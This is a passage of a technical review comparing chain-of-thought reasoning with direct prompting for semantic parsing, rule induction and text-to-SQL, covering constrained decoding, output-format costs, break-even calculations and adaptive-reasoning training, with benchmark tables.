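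A question from List Functions shows how this can happen. The correct rule is to return everything after the first zero, so the list [18, 91, 89, 21, 0, 53, 40, 93] should become [53, 40, 93]. Llama 3.1 405B's explanation was that the rule keeps each number that follows a larger one. The Python function the model wrote from that explanation returns [89, 21, 53, 40]. The model then gave the correct answer, which contradicts both its explanation and its program.

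Their example from MiniSCAN is less convincing. Qwen 2.5 72B misread "thrioks", which swaps the words on either side of it, as a word with its own translation. The only ordinary word in the input was "throds", used three times, so the right answer was a single word repeated. Swapping identical words changes nothing, so Qwen could have got the answer right without knowing the rule.

The gap between 5.32% and 16.65% may also overstate the role of implicit learning. The models stated their rules in separate runs, so a model could have used a better rule to answer the question than the one it stated. The judge had to reject any rule that identified a word's function without spelling it out, even though a vague rule might have helped the model answer.

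Zheng and colleagues then looked only at questions that the models answered correctly with CoT. Cases where the stated rule was wrong but direct prompting succeeded were more common than cases where the stated rule was right but direct prompting failed, by a factor of 7.5 on List Functions and 3.6 on MiniSCAN. These ratios add less evidence than they seem to, because if models rarely state the right rule, they will also rarely state it on the questions that direct prompting gets wrong.

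The difficulty of stating rules only partly applies to few-shot CoT, because the CFQ rationales pair phrases with clauses and never state a general rule. If models struggle mainly with inferring the rule, worked steps might even help. Explanations and answers can also mismatch in few-shot CoT. Codex wrote a correct CFQ parse despite a faulty step, so a faulty rationale doesn't prove that the parse is wrong. Because of this mismatch, a sensible rationale is also poor evidence that the parse is right.

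### More exemplars and longer reasoning

When Zheng and colleagues increased the number of exemplars from three to 15 on COGS and List Functions, the lead of direct prompting grew. This may be because extra exemplars help implicit learning more than they help a model describe the rule. It could also be a floor effect, because two prompts that both score very low with three exemplars can't be far apart. The result may differ when the exemplars contain steps. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* reports that adding more such exemplars mainly helps models trained to reason and has unstable effects on others.

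Zheng and colleagues also tested three models trained to write long rationales, in which they can propose, check and revise a rule. The table compares them with four ordinary models that answered directly. RAVEN consists of incomplete rows of symbols.

| Model | MiniARC | COGS | RAVEN | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B, direct | 23.5 | 20.4 | 23.7 | 22.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, direct | 24.8 | 36.0 | 24.3 | 28.4 |
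| Llama 3.1 405B, direct | 26.7 | 24.4 | 25.3 | 25.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3, direct | 27.5 | 30.8 | 21.1 | 26.5 |
| QwQ-32B, long reasoning | 18.7 | 13.0 | 8.8 | 13.5 |
| o1-mini, long reasoning | 30.2 | 10.6 | 15.3 | 18.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1, long reasoning | 28.9 | 24.0 | 27.6 | 26.8 |

The reasoning models generated about 40 times as many tokens as the ordinary models, or 12 times as many counting the prompt, but their accuracy was similar or lower. Most of these comparisons mix the effect of reasoning with differences in size and developer. QwQ, for instance, has less than half as many parameters as the smallest ordinary model whose size is public.

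DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 are a fairer comparison because they have the same developer and the same number of parameters. R1 scored higher on both symbolic datasets. On COGS, V3 scored 30.8% when answering directly and 14.0% with CoT, while R1 scored 24.0%. Training a model to reason seems to have avoided more than half of the loss from CoT on logical forms, but direct answering still scored higher.

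### Tests on other tasks and newer models

The case against reasoning on symbolic puzzles is out of date. One of the nine datasets was ARC, a collection of grid puzzles. The best score on it in the study was 17.3%, from Gemini 1.5 Pro answering directly. A later comparison, ARC Prize's *which ai reasoning model is best*, lists 5.5% for Grok 3 and 16.5% for Grok 3 Mini with a small amount of reasoning. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that by July 2026 Claude Opus 5 had reached 97.5% with reasoning on the same benchmark's semi-private questions, a score that direct answering could beat by at most 2.5 points.

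The evidence on other kinds of rules is mixed, and none of the tests below used SCAN, MiniSCAN or COGS.

In *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*, Jin, Luo and colleagues (2025) gave models short records of chess, poker, dice and blackjack games with altered rules and asked them to state the rules. Most models identified over 90% of the ordinary rules. On one of the altered chess rules, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 scored 55% to 65%, while the reasoning models, including o3 and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, scored below 25%.

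This supports only part of Zheng and colleagues' explanation. Long reasoning seems to have hurt, but the ordinary models also had to put the rules into words, and they often succeeded. Model size may also account for some of the gap, since Jin and colleagues used a version of R1 about a twentieth the size of V3.

Jin and colleagues describe the harm with an equation for the distance eₖ between the model's current answer and the correct one after step k:

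eₖ = (1 − γₖαₖ) · eₖ₋₁ − γₖεₖ

Here αₖ, between −1 and 1, measures how well the step addresses the remaining error, γₖ is how far the step moves the answer, and εₖ is random error. A relevant step (αₖ above zero) shrinks the remaining error, an irrelevant one leaves it unchanged, and a misleading one enlarges it. A model can thus fail by generating the wrong question or by answering a good question badly. Jin and colleagues add a third way to fail, stopping at the wrong point. The equation assumes that answers can move gradually toward the truth, which suits a parse poorly.

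*SyntaxBench* (2026) tested the same models with reasoning on and off, which avoids the problem of comparing different models. On tasks such as recognizing palindromes, Qwen3.6-27B scored 95.2% without reasoning and 88.6% with it when the prompt had four exemplars. With one exemplar, the scores were 89.9% and 81.9%, so the gap didn't widen here as exemplars were added. Gemma 4 31B scored about the same with and without reasoning. These tasks require little rule learning because the prompt can name them.

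Learning from exemplars alone has limits too, even for newer models. In *TwinICL*, Xue, Lu and colleagues (2026) asked six open models to infer a hidden rule, such as "return the second of five", from example lists of shapes, without instructions. On the text version with 16 exemplars, Gemma 4 31B averaged 95.1% on rules that select one shape but 57.4% on rules that transform the list. The six models almost never learned to reverse three neighboring shapes in a list of seven.

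Two image studies come closer to testing whether showing or naming a rule would help. *Multimodal In-Context Learning with Explicit Rule Induction* (2026) put good examples of rule-finding into the prompt, as few-shot CoT would, and found only limited gains. A 3-billion-parameter model did much better after training on the skill. In *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting* (2026), models saw five solved examples and had to state the rule behind them. They couldn't state most of the rules, and their answers didn't reliably follow the ones they could state. Zheng and colleagues found the reverse on MiniSCAN, where models often answered correctly after stating the wrong rule.

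## The case that the required format, not the reasoning, causes the loss

Zheng and colleagues had the models write their CoT reasoning inside a JSON field, so accuracy may have fallen because the models had to reason and satisfy a strict format in the same output. The reasoning itself may be harmless or even useful. If the format is the cause, a model should do better when it reasons freely and only the final parse has to follow the format.

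### Early evidence from JSON

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, compared plain-text answers with three kinds of structured output on five models. The strictest was JSON mode, in which the provider's software ensures valid JSON. A looser method only told the model which format to use. In the loosest, the model first answered in plain language, then converted its answer to the required format. Each structured output had one field for reasoning and one for the answer.

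On reasoning tasks, stricter methods usually gave lower scores, while the two-step method scored almost the same as plain text. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K when the prompt asked for JSON but nothing enforced it.

| Model | Plain text | JSON, free choice of fields | JSON, prescribed fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 89.3 | 89.7 | 89.2 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 86.5 | 87.0 | 23.4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.0 | 74.7 | 49.3 |
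| Llama 3 8B | 75.1 | 64.7 | 48.9 |

Not all of this is a loss of reasoning ability. About 60% of Claude's JSON outputs on GSM8K had errors that stopped a program from reading them, which might account for most of its 64-point drop. GPT-3.5 made almost no such errors, but when it had to join the last letters of several words in JSON mode, it always put the answer field before the reasoning field. It was therefore in effect answering directly, and the format did harm by removing useful reasoning rather than by competing with it.

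On classification tasks, such as choosing among 49 diagnoses, JSON mode often matched or beat plain text. Tam and colleagues suggest that it helps by narrowing the possible answers. They also tried a newer OpenAI mode that enforces a given set of fields. With it, GPT-4o mini scored lower than in plain text on GSM8K (91.7% vs. 94.6%) but higher on the last-letter task (86.1% vs. 83.1%).

### How constrained decoding changes the output

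Constrained decoding blocks every token that would break a given grammar. At each step, as *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) describes, a program reads the grammar and the output so far and returns the set of tokens that may come next. If Aₜ is that set, the model draws the next token from

p_G(yₜ | x, y₍<ₜ₎) = p(yₜ | x, y₍<ₜ₎) · 1[yₜ ∈ Aₜ] / Σ_{v ∈ Aₜ} p(v | x, y₍<ₜ₎)

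Blocked tokens get a probability of zero, and the others grow in proportion until they sum to one.

Suppose that for the earlier question, "For each stadium, how many concerts are there?", the model gives a probability of 0.70 to "First", which would open a rationale, 0.24 to `SELECT` and 0.06 to `WITH`. A SQL grammar blocks "First", which raises `SELECT` to 0.80 and `WITH` to 0.20. The model then has to start the query without a rationale, so the CoT prompt works like a direct one.

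Masking can also distort a parse when no reasoning is involved. Suppose a table has the columns `stadium_id` and `name`, and the question asks for the stadium's name. The model begins the column with `stadium` 60% of the time and with `name` 40% of the time. After `stadium`, it assigns 90% probability to `_name` and 10% to `_id`. The table has no `stadium_name` column, so the grammar blocks `_name`, and every output that begins with `stadium` becomes `stadium_id`. The query is always valid, but it returns the wrong column 60% of the time.

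The undistorted alternative is to keep the model's own probabilities for whole outputs and discard only the invalid ones:

p(y | x, G) = p(y | x) · 1[y ∈ L(G)] / Σ_{y′ ∈ L(G)} p(y′ | x)

where L(G) is the set of outputs that the grammar allows. In the example, `stadium_id` has a probability of 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 and `name` has 0.4, so the wrong column would appear only 13% of the time. Computing this exactly would require adding up every valid output, which is usually impractical.

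Training can reduce the distortion. In *GrammarRL*, Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues (2026) trained Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters to generate output under a grammar, with higher rewards for outputs that were probable under the original model and from which it could reconstruct the input. Scores averaged 9.8 points higher than with ordinary constrained decoding, so a poor fit between model and grammar caused much of the loss. The tasks were sign-language transcription, sorting scientific papers by subject and finding names in text; none involved logical forms.

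### The cost of asking and the cost of enforcing

Masking is the more obvious possible cause of the loss, but asking for a format in the prompt could also cause it. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) separated the two effects by testing ten models with JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX on competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions and logic puzzles. Each model answered freely, then with a request for the format, then with the same request and constrained decoding. Every format put a reasoning field before the answer, so the models could still reason first.

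For the six open models, which have between 3 and 32 billion parameters, the format request alone lowered scores by 3.9 points on average, and constrained decoding lowered them by another 1.6. Lee and colleagues found a significant effect in 39 of 72 combinations of model, task and format. The effect was already present with the request alone in 36 of these, and depended on constrained decoding in the other three.

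Much of the loss seems to occur because asking for a structured format changes how long the model reasons. Structured outputs were shorter than free-form ones 71% of the time. Correct answers turned into wrong ones most often where the format shortened or lengthened the output most.

Two remedies worked. In two-pass generation, the model answers freely in one call and puts its answer into the format in a second call. This significantly improved scores in 42 of the 72 comparisons and worsened them in two. Letting the model think in a hidden scratchpad before a single formatted output improved scores in 43 comparisons but worsened them in 11. Two-pass generation uses roughly twice as many tokens. On the science questions, two of the open models scored 7 to 8 points higher with two passes than when they answered freely in one. Avoiding the loss from formatting can't explain a gain over free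 answers, so the second call may also have helped the models settle on an answer.

Newer closed models lost almost nothing when decoding was unconstrained. Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano scored 1.2 to 2.5 points higher on average with a format request than without one, while the older GPT-5 nano lost 5.2 points.

Constrained decoding still caused one collapse. Enforcing XML lowered GPT-5.4 nano's accuracy in mathematics by 59 points because the model filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." Enforcing JSON did no harm. Lee and colleagues suspect that OpenAI trained the model for structured output mainly in JSON. This matters for semantic parsing because a grammar written for one company's logical forms will be far less familiar to a model than XML.

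### Leaving room for reasoning in the grammar

*CRANE* (Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical reason why a strict grammar can limit a model. The proof concerns grammars that allow only a finite set of outputs, such as "yes" and "no". Under such a grammar, the model must finish within a fixed number of tokens, however long the input is. A transformer with a fixed number of layers can then solve only problems in TC⁰, the class of problems that fixed-depth circuits can solve. Most complexity theorists believe that this class excludes some simple-sounding problems, such as deciding whether a path leads from one point to another in a network of one-way links.

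The limit disappears if the original grammar, G, is replaced with R G, where R generates a string of reasoning steps. Banerjee and colleagues prove that for any computation whose number of steps is polynomial in the input length, some transformer can carry it out in R, one token per step, and then write the result in G.

The proof doesn't apply directly to logical forms. SQL, SPARQL and first-order logic allow infinitely many parses, and Banerjee and colleagues leave that case open. A parser also has less to compute, because it only has to write the query. If a question asks about a path through a network, the database does the search.

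Their algorithm, CRANE, applies the idea by switching the grammar on and off. The exemplars show formulas between the markers `<<` and `>>`. The model writes freely until it produces `<<`. It can then write only what the grammar allows until it produces `>>`, when the constraint ends. The markers may appear several times because a rationale can contain intermediate formulas.

The main test used GSM-Symbolic, a version of GSM8K in which variables replace the names and numbers. The model has to write a formula, and a solver checks whether it is equivalent to the reference. This is close to semantic parsing, although the model also has to infer which quantities matter. Averaging the published scores of the nine models gives these percentages:

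| Set-up | Correct | Valid |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning, no grammar | 27.0 | 86.0 |
| No reasoning, grammar enforced | 28.3 | 96.2 |
| Free reasoning, no grammar | 31.6 | 88.9 |
| CRANE (free reasoning, grammar enforced in formulas) | 36.7 | 93.7 |

The grammar did not hurt models that answered without reasoning. Reasoning raised accuracy by 4.6 points without the grammar and by 8.4 points with it, so badly formed formulas may have hidden nearly half of the benefit. However, some of the extra gain could come from CRANE also enforcing the grammar on intermediate formulas and restricting them to variables that occur in the problem.

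One problem is to write a formula for the price of hiring a vehicle when some hours are free and later hours cost more than the first. Without reasoning, the constrained model wrote a valid formula that charged for the free hours. With unconstrained reasoning, the model found the right structure but included a call to a nonexistent function, `start_hour_total_seconds()`. CRANE kept the right structure and produced a valid, correct formula.

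### When the grammar is part of the content

Lee and colleagues counted an answer to a mathematics problem as correct even when the JSON around it was invalid, because the JSON only holds the answer. Enforcing the grammar raised the share of valid outputs from 55.7% to 92.2%, but under this scoring, that increase could not by itself raise the number of answers counted as correct.

A logical form is different because its grammar determines what it can mean, and because a database can't run a malformed query. Lee and colleagues warn against extending their results to code and other outputs that must satisfy format constraints to be correct.

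Research on semantic parsing found benefits from constrained decoding before the debate about JSON began. *Constrained Language Models Yield Few-Shot Semantic Parsers* (2021) had GPT-3 translate requests into a restricted form of English that a program can convert to a logical form. In a request about important meetings that last three hours, constrained GPT-3 correctly wrote "meeting that is important", while unconstrained GPT-3 wrote "meeting whose label is important", which is outside the restricted language.

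The same paper has an example of a valid parse with the wrong meaning. Asked for meetings that Alice does not attend, GPT-3 handled the restricted English correctly. But when it had to write the logical form itself, it used `=` instead of `!=`, which requests the meetings she does attend. The grammar allows both symbols, so it can't rule out the wrong one.

Constrained decoding helps less with models trained on the task. *BenchCLAMP* (2022) reports average gains of 2.7% when training data was scarce and less than 1% when it was plentiful. In some settings constrained decoding lowered accuracy, because the researchers had derived the grammar from the training data and it lacked combinations that the test questions needed. This is a serious risk for compositional generalization, since such a grammar can block the new combinations that the benchmark tests.

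*Grammar-Constrained Decoding Makes Large Language Models Better Logical Parsers* (Raspanti, Ozcelebi and Holenderski, 2025) reports the most direct test with prompted models. Thirteen open models translated FOLIO, a set of expert-written logic problems in English, into first-order logic, and the theorem prover Prover9 checked whether each conclusion followed. The models also translated GSM-Symbolic problems into equations for a solver. Both outputs had to be in JSON. For FOLIO, the prompt told the models to list the predicates and constants first, then build the formulas from them, much as some text-to-SQL prompts have a model list the columns before writing the query.

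The table gives the percentage of correct final answers with five exemplars.

| Model | FOLIO, free | FOLIO, grammar | GSM-Symbolic, free | GSM-Symbolic, grammar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 6 | 24 | 18 | 21 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27 | 36 | 28 | 35 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 36 | 26 | 56 | 36 |
| Mistral 22B | 40 | 47 | 42 | 39 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 51 | 55 | 51 | 49 |
| Average of all 13 models | 24 | 32 | 27 | 27 |

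On first-order logic, the grammar helped small models most, and only two of the 13 scored lower with it. When the prompt had no exemplars to show the format, the grammar raised the average even more, from 11% to 30%. On equations, gains for some models offset losses for others. The scores don't separate broken JSON from broken formulas, so part of the improvement may come from fixing the JSON rather than the formulas.

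The loss is clearest in Qwen 2.5 14B. Enforcing the grammar raised its share of runnable equations from 96% to 99% but lowered its accuracy by 20 points. Nearly all of its equations ran with or without the grammar, so enforcing it must have changed what they meant.

Raspanti and colleagues suggest that masking distorts the output of larger models, which can often write valid formulas without help. The grammar may also have been too narrow. It allows no negative numbers and at most six terms in a row, so it could block an equation that the solver would have accepted.

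These experiments don't show whether free reasoning would have helped further. A second experiment by Banerjee and colleagues, also on FOLIO, comes closer to testing this. It used two exemplars and 203 problems. The constrained baseline could reason too, but only in comments inside the formal output. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, with the percentage of runnable formulas in parentheses.

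| Model | Free reasoning, no grammar | Reasoning in comments | CRANE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 Math 7B | 18.7 (54.2) | 28.1 (76.9) | 31.0 (75.9) |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37.0 (70.9) | 37.4 (87.7) | 42.4 (87.7) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.0 (57.1) | 39.4 (86.2) | 46.3 (85.7) |

Free reasoning without a grammar did worst, mainly because so many of its formulas wouldn't run. With the grammar still enforced, moving the reasoning out of the comments added between 6 and 14 correct answers per model. Each gain could be due to chance, but all three models improved. On logical forms, the best results came from reasoning freely and enforcing the grammar on the parse. Dropping the grammar lost more correct answers than confining the reasoning to comments.

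Grammars also help with temporal logic, which describes the order of events and is useful for instructing robots. For example, "Go to the red room and push the box into the green room" becomes `◇(red_room ∧ ◇green_room)`, where ◇ means "eventually". *Grammar-Forced Translation of Natural Language to Temporal Logic using LLMs* (English, Simon and colleagues, 2025) enforced the grammar both when training a small T5 model and when using it. At each step the model chose among at most 20 tokens instead of about 32,000. Accuracy was 5.5% higher on average than with earlier systems, and 14.1% higher in unfamiliar domains. The system also has a new way of replacing phrases such as "the red room" with placeholders, so the improvement can't be attributed to the grammar alone.

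Format problems explain only some of the losses from reasoning in text-to-SQL. A grammar could have prevented some of the invalid queries in *Divide and Prompt*, but not the losses that Zhai and colleagues found on BIRD, because reasoning made more queries runnable there. Tai and colleagues had Codex reason in ordinary sentences, without JSON or constrained decoding, so error propagation is a better explanation for its loss.

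### Model capacity and the size of the format

Some researchers doubt that requiring even JSON hurts performance in general. In *Capacity, Not Format*, Fan (2026) cites a causal analysis by Yuan and colleagues that found no effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios. Other studies may have found effects because prompts that ask for a format also tend to be longer and more detailed.

To test this, Fan wrote a plain-text prompt that requires the same information as a long JSON form: a statement of the problem, the known values, an approach, and steps with checks. The table shows accuracy on 100 hard mathematics problems.

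| Model | Short prompt, free reasoning | Detailed prompt, plain text | Detailed prompt, JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 89.0 | 88.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7 | 80.7 | 52.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 62.3 | 53.7 | 34.3 |

The detailed instructions lowered Haiku's score by 8 points, and JSON lowered it by another 28. On easy problems, JSON changed no model's score by more than 4 points. Fan concludes that a format hurts performance only when a problem already takes up most of a model's capacity.

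Differences in set-up may explain why Fan found a loss for Haiku and Lee and colleagues found none for the same model. Fan at first limited outputs to 2,048 tokens, and 49% of Haiku's JSON answers hit the limit. With 8,192 tokens, the limit that Lee and colleagues used, Haiku scored 84.0%. The size of the form also matters. With a single reasoning field, as in the formats of Lee and colleagues, Haiku scored 90.3%, slightly above its score with free reasoning in the same batch of tests. Truncation doesn't explain GPT-4o mini's loss, because none of its answers hit the limit and raising the limit brought almost no improvement.

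Removing the space to write out reasoning had the largest effect. GPT-4o mini's accuracy fell from 60% to 10% when it had to answer through a function call and wrote only the call's arguments.

Whether strong models are immune is less certain. When Fan later repeated the test with the long form, Sonnet scored 60% and 63%. Fan attributes the low scores to a change in the provider's system, since Sonnet's other scores stayed the same. Claude Opus 4.7's score on 133 competition problems fell from 96.2% to 91.0% with JSON, but this difference could be due to chance.

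Fan didn't test constrained decoding with a grammar. *The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) tested decoding that enforces a JSON schema on three models with fewer than 2 billion parameters. Enforcement raised the share of valid outputs from 61.5% to 100% and lowered the share of correct answers from 19.7% to 11.0%. But many of the correct answers without enforcement were in outputs that a program couldn't use. The share of answers that were both correct and usable fell only from 12.0% to 11.0%.

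Another of Ray's tests comes closer to semantic parsing. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model had to turn 200 meeting requests into calendar commands with a date, time, duration, attendee and topic. All outputs were valid with and without enforcement, but enforcing the schema during decoding lowered accuracy from 91.5% to 48.0%. In 102 of the 104 failures, only the duration was wrong. For example, a request for a 30-minute meeting produced a command for 180 minutes. The cause may therefore be how this model wrote numbers under the schema, rather than a general failure to understand the requests. On Ray's other tasks, enforcement raised the accuracy of SmolLM2, a model of similar size whose JSON was poor without it.

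## How much reasoning pays, and for which queries

Whether written reasoning steps help depends on how often they are right, how much a wrong step hurts, and how well the model does without them. A short formula combines these factors.

### The break-even condition

Let d be accuracy under direct prompting and r the chance that every step of a rationale is right. Let a be the accuracy of the parse after a fully correct rationale, and b its accuracy after a rationale with at least one mistake. Accuracy with CoT is then

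r·a + (1 − r)·b

CoT wins when this exceeds d. If a is greater than b, the condition becomes

r > (d − b) / (a − b)

In tests by Tai and colleagues, Codex's accuracy on Spider with direct prompting was d = 0.632. Suppose that a = 0.95, b = 0.05, and each step is right 95% of the time, independently of the others. These three assumed values are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for Codex. The threshold is then 0.582 / 0.90 = 0.647. All steps of an eight-step rationale are right with probability 0.95⁸ = 0.663, which is above the threshold, so the rationale is better than direct prompting. With nine steps the probability falls to 0.630, and direct prompting is better.

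The table changes one value at a time. The last two rows use Codex's direct accuracy on Spider's easy and extra-hard questions.

| Change | Threshold for r | Most steps that still pay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.647 | 8 |
| Each step right 98% of the time | 0.647 | 21 |
| Each step right 90% of the time | 0.647 | 4 |
| a = 0.80 | 0.776 | 4 |
| b = 0.30 | 0.511 | 13 |
| d = 0.868 (easy questions) | 0.909 | 1 |
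| d = 0.360 (extra-hard questions) | 0.344 | 20 |

By this calculation, steps should be nearly useless on easy questions, while even unreliable steps should help on hard ones. But Codex lost accuracy with CoT on both easy and extra-hard questions. The formula can explain the loss on extra-hard questions only if *a* or the reliability of the steps is much lower there, which is plausible. As questions get harder, both direct accuracy and the quality of the rationale fall, and CoT gains only if direct accuracy falls faster.

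### Testing the assumption of independent errors

The calculation assumes that steps fail independently and that *a* doesn't change with the length of the rationale. An experiment by Zhou and colleagues tests both assumptions. Codex had to join the last letters of the words in a list, so that "think, machine" gives "ke". The CoT exemplars name the last letter of each word and then join the letters. The least-to-most exemplars start from the answer for a shorter list and add one letter at a time.

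If every word adds the same independent risk of error, accuracy on 12-word lists should be the cube of accuracy on four-word lists. The table compares the percentage of lists Codex got right with the percentage predicted from its four-word accuracy.

| Words in the list | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoT | 84.2 | 69.2 | 50.2 | 39.8 | 31.8 |
| CoT, predicted | – | 77.3 | 70.9 | 65.1 | 59.7 |
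| Least-to-most | 94.0 | 88.4 | 83.0 | 76.4 | 74.0 |
| Least-to-most, predicted | – | 91.1 | 88.4 | 85.7 | 83.1 |

CoT accuracy on 12 words is about half of what it would be if errors on each word were independent, and adding exemplars doesn't close the gap. With eight exemplars, Codex scored 91.0% on four words but 38.4% on 12, where the predicted score is 75%.

The extra errors come from joining the letters. In all five CoT failures that Zhou and colleagues print, Codex named every last letter correctly and then joined them wrongly. For "pattern, vote, afterwards, solemn", it listed n, e, s and n, then wrote "ness", perhaps because "ness" is a common English ending. This means that correct steps are less likely to lead to a correct output as the output gets longer. Least-to-most prompting is less prone to this error because each join adds a single letter, but joining is still its weak point.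 Of the 20 failures on 12-word lists that Zhou and colleagues examined, 19 involved a letter that Codex dropped or added while joining, and only one involved a wrong last letter.

Word problems differ in that the final output is one number, however long the reasoning. On GSM8K, Codex with CoT solved 76.7% of two-step problems. If steps succeed independently and at the same rate, it should solve 67.1% of three-step problems and 58.8% of four-step problems, and the actual scores were 67.3% and 59.4%. For problems with five or more steps, the score was 39.1%, against predictions of 51% for five, 45% for six and 39% for seven, so errors may accumulate a little faster in longer problems. The calculation therefore works quite well when the last step is trivial. A parse is more like the string of letters, because the model still has to write it out in full.

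The steep fall doesn't make direct prompting better on this task, because Codex got no lists of any length right without steps. Since d was zero, even a 32% success rate was a gain. Newer models can do much better without steps. On the character-level tasks in *SyntaxBench*, Qwen3.6-27B did better with its reasoning switched off, and direct accuracy was close to perfect. The paper suggests that on tasks this close to solved, reasoning mostly adds variation in how the model writes its answer. But reasoning doesn't hurt on all such tasks. DeepSeek-R1-32B, which always reasons, scored 99.8% at finding the longest string in a list.

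### When a wrong step does no harm

The value of b matters as much as the reliability of the steps, and it can be above zero for several reasons. The model may ignore its own rationale, as Codex did on at least one CFQ question and as many models did on MiniSCAN. A wrong query may also return the right rows by luck. If b is greater than d, CoT does better however bad the steps are, and the gain must come from the extra computation or the extra text rather than the content of the steps.

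A model can also correct a mistake before it writes the parse. *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough* (2025) finds that models trained to reason check their work a good deal within individual steps. For such a model, r is hard to define because a rationale can contain both a wrong step and its correction.

A model can also correct a parse after producing it. In *SQL-of-Thought*, a model given a list of common SQL errors diagnoses a failed query and rewrites it. On 100 Spider questions, this loop raised accuracy from 85% to 95% with Claude 3 Opus and from 85% to 89% with GPT-5. The reference answer triggers these revisions, and the gain would probably be smaller without it. Database error messages seldom help, since 95% to 99% of the queries already ran and most of the remaining errors were valid queries with the wrong meaning.

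### A model that decides when to reason

If easy queries need no reasoning steps and hard ones do, the obvious solution is to let the model decide when to use them. Jang and colleagues trained Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, an open coding model, to make this decision in a system called AutoThinkSQL.

The model first attempted each BIRD training question 16 times without reasoning and 16 times with it. If all 16 direct attempts were correct, the question became an example of direct answering. If any direct attempt failed and at least one reasoned attempt succeeded, it became an example of reasoning. The remaining questions were discarded. Supervised training then taught the model to imitate one correct output per example, drawn at random.

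This produced 1,356 direct examples and 4,625 with reasoning. The rule strongly favors reasoning, so these counts don't show that reasoning helps on three-quarters of the questions. For example, a question that the model solves 15 times out of 16 directly and once out of 16 with reasoning still becomes a reasoning example, although the break-even condition would assign it to direct answering.

Jang and colleagues also trained one model that always reasons and one that never does, each on the questions that its own mode had solved at least once. The model solved 5,873 questions with reasoning and 5,352 without, a difference of about 500. But the adaptive set has 108 more questions than the always-reasoning set. If all the counts come from the same attempts, the model solved these 108 questions in all 16 direct attempts and never with reasoning.

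The table gives execution accuracy on the two development sets, for a single greedy output and for a vote over eight samples. The last two columns give the average number of output tokens per attempt. The "preference" rows show results for models given a second round of training.

| Training and mode | Spider, greedy | Spider, vote | BIRD, greedy | BIRD, vote | Tokens, Spider | Tokens, BIRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
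| None | 82.5 | 82.8 | 55.8 | 56.2 | 33 | 52 |
| Supervised, never reasons | 83.8 | 84.2 | 56.91 | 57.8 | 35 | 64 |
| Supervised, always reasons | 84.6 | 87.1 | 56.88 | 59.8 | 236 | 321 |
| Supervised, adaptive | 85.3 | 86.7 | 57.2 | 60.2 | 187 | 275 |
| + preference, never reasons | 84.2 | 84.5 | 57.6 | 58.0 | 33 | 55 |
| + preference, always reasons | 69.1 | 83.3 | 54.0 | 59.6 | 234 | 325 |
| + preference, adaptive | 86.2 | 86.8 | 58.2 | 60.3 | 176 | 265 |

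After supervised training, with a single output per question, reasoning made no difference on BIRD and gained 0.8 points on Spider, about eight questions. With voting, it gained 2.0 points on BIRD and 2.9 on Spider. Voting added less than one point to the direct model's score and 2.5 to 2.9 points to the reasoning model's. Jang and colleagues attribute this to the direct model's tendency to repeat the same query across samples, whereas the reasoning model's rationales differ, so their mistakes can cancel out.

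The adaptive model reasons more often as Spider's difficulty level rises, and it uses 21% fewer tokens than the always-reasoning model on Spider and 14% fewer on BIRD. After supervised training, it is less than one point more accurate than that model, which is within the noise. The untrained model also reasoned more often on harder questions when the prompt let it choose, though much less often overall. Jang and colleagues report how often the model reasons at each difficulty level, but not how accurate it is with and without reasoning at each level. Their results therefore show that a model can learn to reason less often on easy queries, but not whether reasoning raises accuracy on hard ones.

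### What the tokens buy

The reasoning model generated about five times as many tokens as the direct one on BIRD and nearly seven times as many on Spider, and took four to six times as long. At this scale, using the extra tokens to sample more direct outputs and vote gives about the same accuracy as using them for reasoning. On Spider, eight direct samples with voting used about 280 tokens and scored 84.2%, while one reasoned output used 236 and scored 84.6%. On BIRD, eight direct samples used about 510 tokens and scored 57.8%, while one reasoned output used 321 and scored 56.9%.

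Eight reasoned samples do better than either. Compared with eight direct samples, they use roughly 56,000 extra output tokens on Spider for each additional question answered correctly, and about 100,000 on BIRD. That may be acceptable for a quarterly financial report but far too many for a search box.

The bill also covers the prompt, which has to include the schema. In a BIRD experiment in *Uncovering the Impact of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025), prompts averaged 965 tokens, reference queries 44, and rationales with queries 404. By that count, reasoning multiplies the output by nine but adds only about a third to the total. Reasoning still lengthens the wait, since a model writes its output one token at a time. Systems that chain several reasoning calls cost far more. One pass of SQL-of-Thought over Spider's 1,034 development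 questions with Claude 3 Opus took five hours and cost $42.58, or about four cents a question.

### Preference training: a conflict between two studies

In the table above, the model that always reasons fell from 84.6% to 69.1% on Spider after preference training. Liu and colleagues had found almost the opposite a year earlier, when reasoning made the same kind of training work.

Both studies used direct preference optimization (DPO). The model sees pairs of outputs, one preferred (y⁺) and one rejected (y⁻), and training minimizes

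−log σ( β·log[p(y⁺|x) / p_ref(y⁺|x)] − β·log[p(y⁻|x) / p_ref(y⁻|x)] )

where p_ref is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the preferred output gains probability relative to the rejected one. A larger β penalizes the model more for moving away from the frozen copy.

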